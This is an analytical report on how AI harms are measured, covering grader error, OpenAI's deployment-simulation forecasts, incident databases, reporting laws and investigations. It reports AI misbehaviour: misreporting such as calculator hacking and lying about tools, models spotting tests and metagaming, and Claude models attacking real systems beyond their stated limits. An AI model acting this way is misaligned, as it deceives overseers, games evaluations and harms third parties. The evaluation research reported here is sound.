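The company that runs the chatbot draws a random sample of replies and removes identifying information, such as names and account details. A grader then decides whether each reply shows a particular failure, such as helping someone plan a crime. The failure rate is the share of sampled replies that the grader labels as failures. For example, 20 failures in 200,000 replies is a rate of 10 per 100,000, with an exact 95% Poisson confidence interval of 6 to 15 per 100,000.

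That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes, which can matter far more when failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a grader catches 90% of these messages but flags 0.1% of the others. In 10 million messages, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 real cases and flag about 10,000 harmless messages. The measured rate would be 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%.

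A company that knows how often its grader is wrong can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives a true rate of (0.109% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%. But if the false alarm rate were 0.105%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of only 0.0044%. To measure the false alarm rate that precisely, people would have to check about 1.5 million harmless messages by hand.

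### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Later that month, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of distress and how much the model's replies had improved. In the table below, the row on falling test failures is calculated from the two rows above it.

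| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies in hard tests, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in hard tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on those tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
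| Estimated fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

Using a figure of 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society estimated how many people these shares represent. About 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Some users appear in more than one column. The shares of users and of messages can also measure different things. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

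The test results don't reliably show how much safety improved in real use. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the tests but by an estimated 65% in real use. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so a model's improvement on them can be larger or smaller than its improvement on typical conversations.

The estimated 65% fall in failures in real use is the most relevant of these results, but also the hardest to assess. OpenAI gives no failure rate before or after the update, no sample size and no confidence interval. The rate could have fallen from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave a tenth as many bad replies. The estimate also counts any reply that does not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines as a failure, so it does not separate minor lapses from dangerous advice.

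The model update may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also gave users more access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved sensitive conversations to safer models. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

As a partly independent check, clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, compared with the 50% expected if each had called half of the replies undesirable at random. With that baseline, their agreement would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on the chance-corrected scale used in the Nairobi study, higher than that of the Nairobi doctors but still far from consensus.

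Total harm also depends on how many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and one billion by September (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If the share of users in distress stayed the same, a 65% lower failure rate with 25% more users would mean 56% fewer bad replies in total.

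### Updates since October 2025

OpenAI's February update gave no new failure rates. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains, but only from internal tests of difficult cases. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

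These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting points. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

The tests across several conversations cover risks that grading one conversation at a time can miss. For example, a question about medicine doses may look harmless to a grader that sees only that conversation, even if the same user wrote about suicide the day before. ChatGPT now keeps short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time, so it can take earlier conversations into account. A grader would need the same notes to judge whether the reply was safe.

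In August 2026, the research group Transluce published an independent test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear cases, such as role play about suicide. This supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, though a simulation can't measure how often real users get bad replies.

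### How deployment simulation works

Measuring failures in use has an obvious drawback, which is that users have already received the bad replies. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way for OpenAI to estimate these rates earlier. *Deployment simulation* gives an unreleased model real past conversations to continue and counts how often it misbehaves. It has five steps:

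1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each one and calculate how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
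5. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step can prove the forecast wrong, which is unusual among tests of language models. If a company publishes its forecasts before release, outsiders can also check whether it later changes its account of what it expected.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or whether a small problem would grow over the next twenty messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns.

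### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the rest involve dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies.

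Forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release.

OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons with the simulation over three releases. In 13 of them, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

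Three of the six mistakes made with the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they could not show any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Neither did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, where the simulation was right in eight cases and the prompts in nine, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large.

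OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

But much of that correlation arises because some failures are always more common than others. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

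The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
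| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These are failure rates in actual use, which OpenAI's October 2025 figures did not include. They show that an improvement may not last. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became 2.5 times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although the simulation had forecast a slight fall. The figures can't be compared with the 80% fall OpenAI announced in October, because the model and the measure were different.

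### Why assuming no change did about as well

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates, but the results did not support this. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

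Lower scores are better. The simulation scored lower than the old rates for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66).

Common failures affect this average much more than rare ones do. Inventing facts counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted almost as heavily in its favour. With invented facts excluded, the simulation would have done better than the other method. A single release with 20 kinds of misbehaviour is too little data to show which method is better.

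A single copying error in the registered analysis put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were, and the simulation appeared more accurate on average, though not by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and published the corrected result.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This favours the method, because a company mostly needs warning of large changes, but false warnings about stable behaviour make a method harder to act on.

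The simulation did better in the comparison with difficult prompts, where it had a lower score for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers converted test scores into expected rates by fitting a line for each kind of content to results from only three earlier models.

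### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall by 85%, from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The graders later found 35.2 cases per 100,000, more than triple the previous rate and about 21 times the forecast.

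To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations. If the simulation were perfectly realistic, this rerun would produce the same failure rates as real use. Any difference comes from the simulated environment, for example from web tools that behave differently. Comparing the rerun with the original forecast then shows how much of the error came from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's:

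forecast / actual = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / actual)

The two parts can cancel out. If older conversations doubled the forecast and an unrealistic environment halved it, the result would be correct by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own system. They have since fixed this software. The error therefore looks correctable, but confirming that will require forecasts for later models.

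Timing also affects the results. The researchers tracked GPT-5-series models weekly and found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during these periods, and users' requests may have changed too. A company that compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could therefore mistake ordinary variation for progress.

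### Looking for unknown failures

A simulation can also reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. Williams and colleagues knew of only one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over this period, calculator hacking, and their automated audit would have found it in GPT-5.1 before release. But they ran the audit after release, and finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

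An audit of GPT-5.4 covering about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. They assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. Even if both assumptions hold, a behaviour just below the limit could appear almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

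OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happened once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Stress tests and methods for estimating rare events are still needed for such cases.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Using real conversations should make tests harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, their term for any reasoning about how people or software might be checking its work.

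| | Real use | Simulation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The other tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios that give a model an incentive to deceive or cheat. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py", often made them recognizable as tests. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

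The graders judged more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations that such reasoning had affected GPT-5.2's decisions. This is a reason to distrust good scores on those tests, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would have behaved without the clues.

A new model may be more likely than GPT-5.2 to recognize the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, but a new model has to continue conversations that an older model wrote, and it might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it, which the two searches of its reasoning would miss.

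### Simulating AI agents

An agent that writes software may use hundreds of tools in one task, and their results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could also cause the damage that a simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

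When the imitating model had no extra information, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated version of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

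Simulated failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to those in the employees' real tasks. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misalignment in most categories. These results suggest that agents can be simulated realistically, at least when a company has a full record of the code. OpenAI's employees may give agents different work than its customers do, so the rates may not apply more widely.

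### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't repeat most of this work because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. They can use WildChat, a set of one million conversations with people who used ChatGPT models for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to make their chats public. Williams and colleagues used three GPT-5 models to rewrite the final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

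Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. About 95% of estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too rough to show that a new model is 20% safer. The WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the models in the original conversations never behaved that way.

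Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimates' errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, than for the other categories. The exact number is doubtful, because they also give an average error of only 3.6 times across eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. A large gap still makes sense, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before agents were common, and in 3% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only a greeting.

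Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for hiding uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

WildChat may also give better estimates of failure rates for OpenAI's models than for others, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. Other companies could check this by comparing these estimates with their own private failure rates and publishing the results.

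### How this evidence compares with crash data

Chatbot companies know more exactly than carmakers how much people use their products, because their systems record every reply, but they know much less about harm. Whether an airbag deployed is a matter of fact, whereas a grader has to judge from the text whether a chatbot's reply was a failure. The grader's label can't show whether a user acted on bad advice, or whether someone who received a good reply was hurt anyway.

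Deployment simulation does not solve this problem, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If a grader missed half of all dangerous replies in both, the forecast could match the measured result exactly while the true rate was twice as high. The visible reasoning that some graders rely on is also becoming less dependable, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for UK AISI.

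The main study also leaves out much of how people use OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, coding agents, other companies' products built on the models, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may choose temporary chats for the subjects where a bad reply would do the most harm. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, but it includes every passenger's trip on the streets it covers.

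Outsiders also have fewer ways to check the results. IIHS could classify Waymo's crashes itself because federal rules require the company to report them, and insurers had their own claims records. OpenAI chooses the sample, writes the definitions, runs the graders and publishes the totals. Registering its forecasts limits how far it can adjust them afterwards, but nobody outside the company can recount the failures. An independent auditor with access to a random sample could recount them without making the conversations public.

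Most of these failures also have no human baseline. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 replies of all kinds, but nobody knows how often friends, teachers or crisis-line volunteers would respond badly to the same messages. A comparison would need the failure rate per message about self-harm, since most of the 100,000 replies were about other subjects. Clinicians could reply to a sample of these messages, and other clinicians could rate both their replies and the model's without knowing which were which. The study of an earlier version of AI Consult came close to this for medical advice, because its reviewers also judged the clinicians' original notes.

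## Incident reports, incident databases and investigations

Grading a chatbot's replies doesn't show what happens afterwards. If a user acts on bad advice and gets hurt, or a criminal uses a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, the harm is more likely to appear in a newspaper or court file than in a company's failure rates. Incident databases collect such cases, and investigators sometimes reconstruct one in detail.

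### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, lists cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit cases, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to include them. Most of the material is news coverage (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026), and the editors merge articles about the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The database recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Editors keep adding older cases, so these totals can still change.

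OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software instead of editors to find and classify events in the news. A news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then assess the individual articles and change an event's label if most of its articles fit the other one. About ten events a day remain. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

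The monitor covers incidents more broadly than the database, which is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and Stanford HAI gives a six-month average of 326 a month.

Events recorded as hazards can be very loosely connected to harm. By September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Of 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September, eight were hazards, and seven of those were warnings, proposals or promises, such as a speech by China's spy chief. Two entries covered the same call by heads of AI companies to slow development. Speeches about AI risk can therefore raise the total even if nobody is harmed.

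The databases are better at revealing new kinds of harm. Before 2023, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the AI Incident Database. Since then, deepfake videos have caused more recorded incidents than all three combined, according to Booth. A company that tests only its own chatbot's replies would not have noticed this change.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

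Recorded incidents rise with use and with news coverage, so the 55% increase from 2024 to 2025 could simply mean that people used AI 55% more. If use doubled and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, then incidents per use fell by 22%.

The count could also level off while the harm grows, because newspapers may stop covering deepfake scams once they become routine. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that reported cases are only a fraction of the harm people experience. By its own description, the database contains "public incidents", not all those known in the industry.

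The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is not a harm rate, because its denominator is news events, which increase whenever companies launch products or politicians debate AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also analyses shares of coverage, across 14 themes. Such figures can show how journalists' attention is shifting.

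A survey avoids some of these problems because it starts with a known number of organisations. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of organisations that had AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. But the organisations may have used AI much more in the second year, and they could report only the incidents they had noticed.

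Trends in severity are uncertain too. Researchers at MIT use language models to grade the harm in each entry of the AI Incident Database. To check the grades, they had two experts independently rate ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Several models agreed at least as well with the experts' final joint ratings, but that is a low standard, so a small rise in average severity could come from how the model grades cases.

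The public can easily mistake these counts for measurements of risk. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, recount a case from early 2026. A blog post by the database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a headline in The Guardian attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### News reports compared with mandatory crash reports

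Driverless cars are a rare case where a news-based incident record can be checked against a more complete one. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, although the dates span 74.

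The database listed zero to four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers also tested a method borrowed from disease surveillance. It assigns each month to one of six phases, which include rapid growth and a stable level of harm, based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. The phases assigned from the two records matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with about eight (9.7%) expected by chance.

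Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the months, so the method assigned those months to a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so none of its months could be in that phase. The two records could therefore have matched in at most 39 months.

The records also cover different events. California's include minor bumps that no newspaper would report, while the database includes cases from other places and some in which a person was supervising the car. News coverage might follow severe crashes more closely than collisions in general. But at least one large change does not show up in the database. After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none.

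From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 driverless-car incidents, while California's test cars drove 23.4 million miles. The number of incidents per month stayed flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 each month, which over four years would take it from about 2.2 to 1.1.

Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. This is plausible, but 39 incidents are too few to confirm it. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents also come from several places, while the mileage data cover only California.

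Because the automatic method failed, the researchers propose that experts read the reports and decide which phase a type of incident is in. As a demonstration, they pick out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, an early Cruise incident in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They then judge risk by assuming that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. That assumption may often be right, but an expert who makes it can't discover that the cars have become more dangerous.

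### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make or see. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. As a substitute for exposure, they added up the stars, a kind of bookmark, given to eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They halved the weight of each star every two years because old tools fall out of use.

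They then fitted a curve to the number of incidents:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × t + c × t² + d × search interest + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and search interest is how often people googled "deepfake". The monthly risk score is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents. The score rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, so the researchers concluded that deepfake harm had become a lasting problem.

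GitHub stars are a weak measure of how much a tool is used. They show how many programmers took an interest in it, but one person may make a single video with it and another may make thousands. People who use commercial apps may never visit GitHub. Booth cites an estimate from January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day, none of which would have changed the number of stars.

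The researchers got similar results when they halved the weight of stars every six or twelve months instead. This offers limited reassurance, because the curve can compensate for any steady error in exposure. If real use grew 3% a month faster than the stars, a model with the correct exposure would have a value of b about 0.03 lower and exactly the same expected number of incidents. For the same reason, the curve would hide a steady rise in the harm done per deepfake.

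The method can therefore detect a sudden jump in reported incidents, but it can't measure how dangerous each use of the technology is. The paper attributes the jump to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, which is doubtful because both appeared on GitHub in 2023, more than a year after the jump.

### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could make records more complete, as it has for driverless cars. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report incidents.

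| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Large developers of such models |
| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same events as in California |
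| Usual deadline | 15 days for high-risk systems, or 10 after a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Must they report exposure? | No | No | No |

California's threshold is especially high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave one user fatal medical advice would probably not qualify. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that both the EU and California rules cover only the most serious cases.

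The laws also start at different times. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The EU's reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026, the date Santoro gave in April 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

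Outsiders will see little of this information. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary. None of the laws requires developers to disclose how much people use their systems, so even a complete set of reports would give the number of incidents but not the rate. The federal order on driverless-car crashes and American reports on faulty medical devices have the same gap, though Waymo fills it for its own cars by publishing their mileage.

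Companies have a strong reason not to record more than they must. As McGregor explains, a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone is what that person's lawyer would want. In March 2026, an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar cases were pending. Aviation has a better reporting record partly because people who report mistakes expect their reports to be used for learning rather than punishment.

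McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and companies object less. But starting there would leave out many of the harms that the public databases record, such as discrimination and delusions that a chatbot encourages. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

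### Two crashes that investigators reconstructed

Investigating a single case can show why a system failed, which counting thousands of cases may never reveal, but it can't show how often harm happens.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was about to enter the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

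The NTSB also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the automated system was driving. The agency named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. The investigation identified several faults that Uber or another company could correct, whereas a crash database would record one death.

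Uber later replayed the sensor data through updated software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, early enough to brake. This was good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault, but the replay did not test other situations in which the new software might fail.

The Cruise case shows how much an incident record can depend on the company's own account. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have realised that she might be under the car.

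Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits after learning of the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The omission would not have changed a table of crashes, which would show one injury crash either way. But it mattered for understanding the danger, because the initial collision was hard to avoid, while the dragging resulted from a serious software fault.

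### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case nine days earlier.

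The way these cases came to light shows that many incidents can go unrecorded. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The incidents apparently injured nobody, so they probably fell below California's reporting threshold. The public learned of them because the company chose to publish.

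The four incidents involved seven test runs out of 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. That rate is almost meaningless because most of the transcripts came from tasks with no comparable opportunity for harm. The first search found six of the runs among 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate probably understates how often such incidents happen when a model has instructions to attack a target and an unintended connection to real targets.

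Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The revised explanation means that the models need to change too, whereas the earlier one suggested that fixing the test setup would be enough.

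### Replaying an incident to measure a rate

The main advantage of investigating a language model is that researchers can rerun the same situation. A company can return the model to a chosen point in a transcript and let it continue many times, whereas nobody can repeat a fatal crash with the same driver and pedestrian. If the model takes a harmful action in 40 of 50 replays, the estimated rate for that situation is 80%. Researchers can then change one detail and see whether the rate changes, which is much stronger evidence about the cause than the model's own explanation.

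Anthropic used this method on three of the incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When the researchers added clues that it lacked permission, the rate of attacks fell significantly.

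Replays can also show that a single outcome was lucky. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, had stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but in most of the replays it continued. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

To compare models, Anthropic simulated the situation with a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is evidence of improvement on the same test, but its strength depends on the number of runs. With ten runs per model, the 95% intervals would overlap, at 44% to 97% for Mythos 5 and 7% to 65% for a newer model. With 100 runs per model, they would no longer overlap, at 71% to 87% and 21%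 to 40%.

The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might take such actions less often in a real system. But Mythos 5 had also stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Such statements are therefore weak evidence that a model would behave better outside a simulation.

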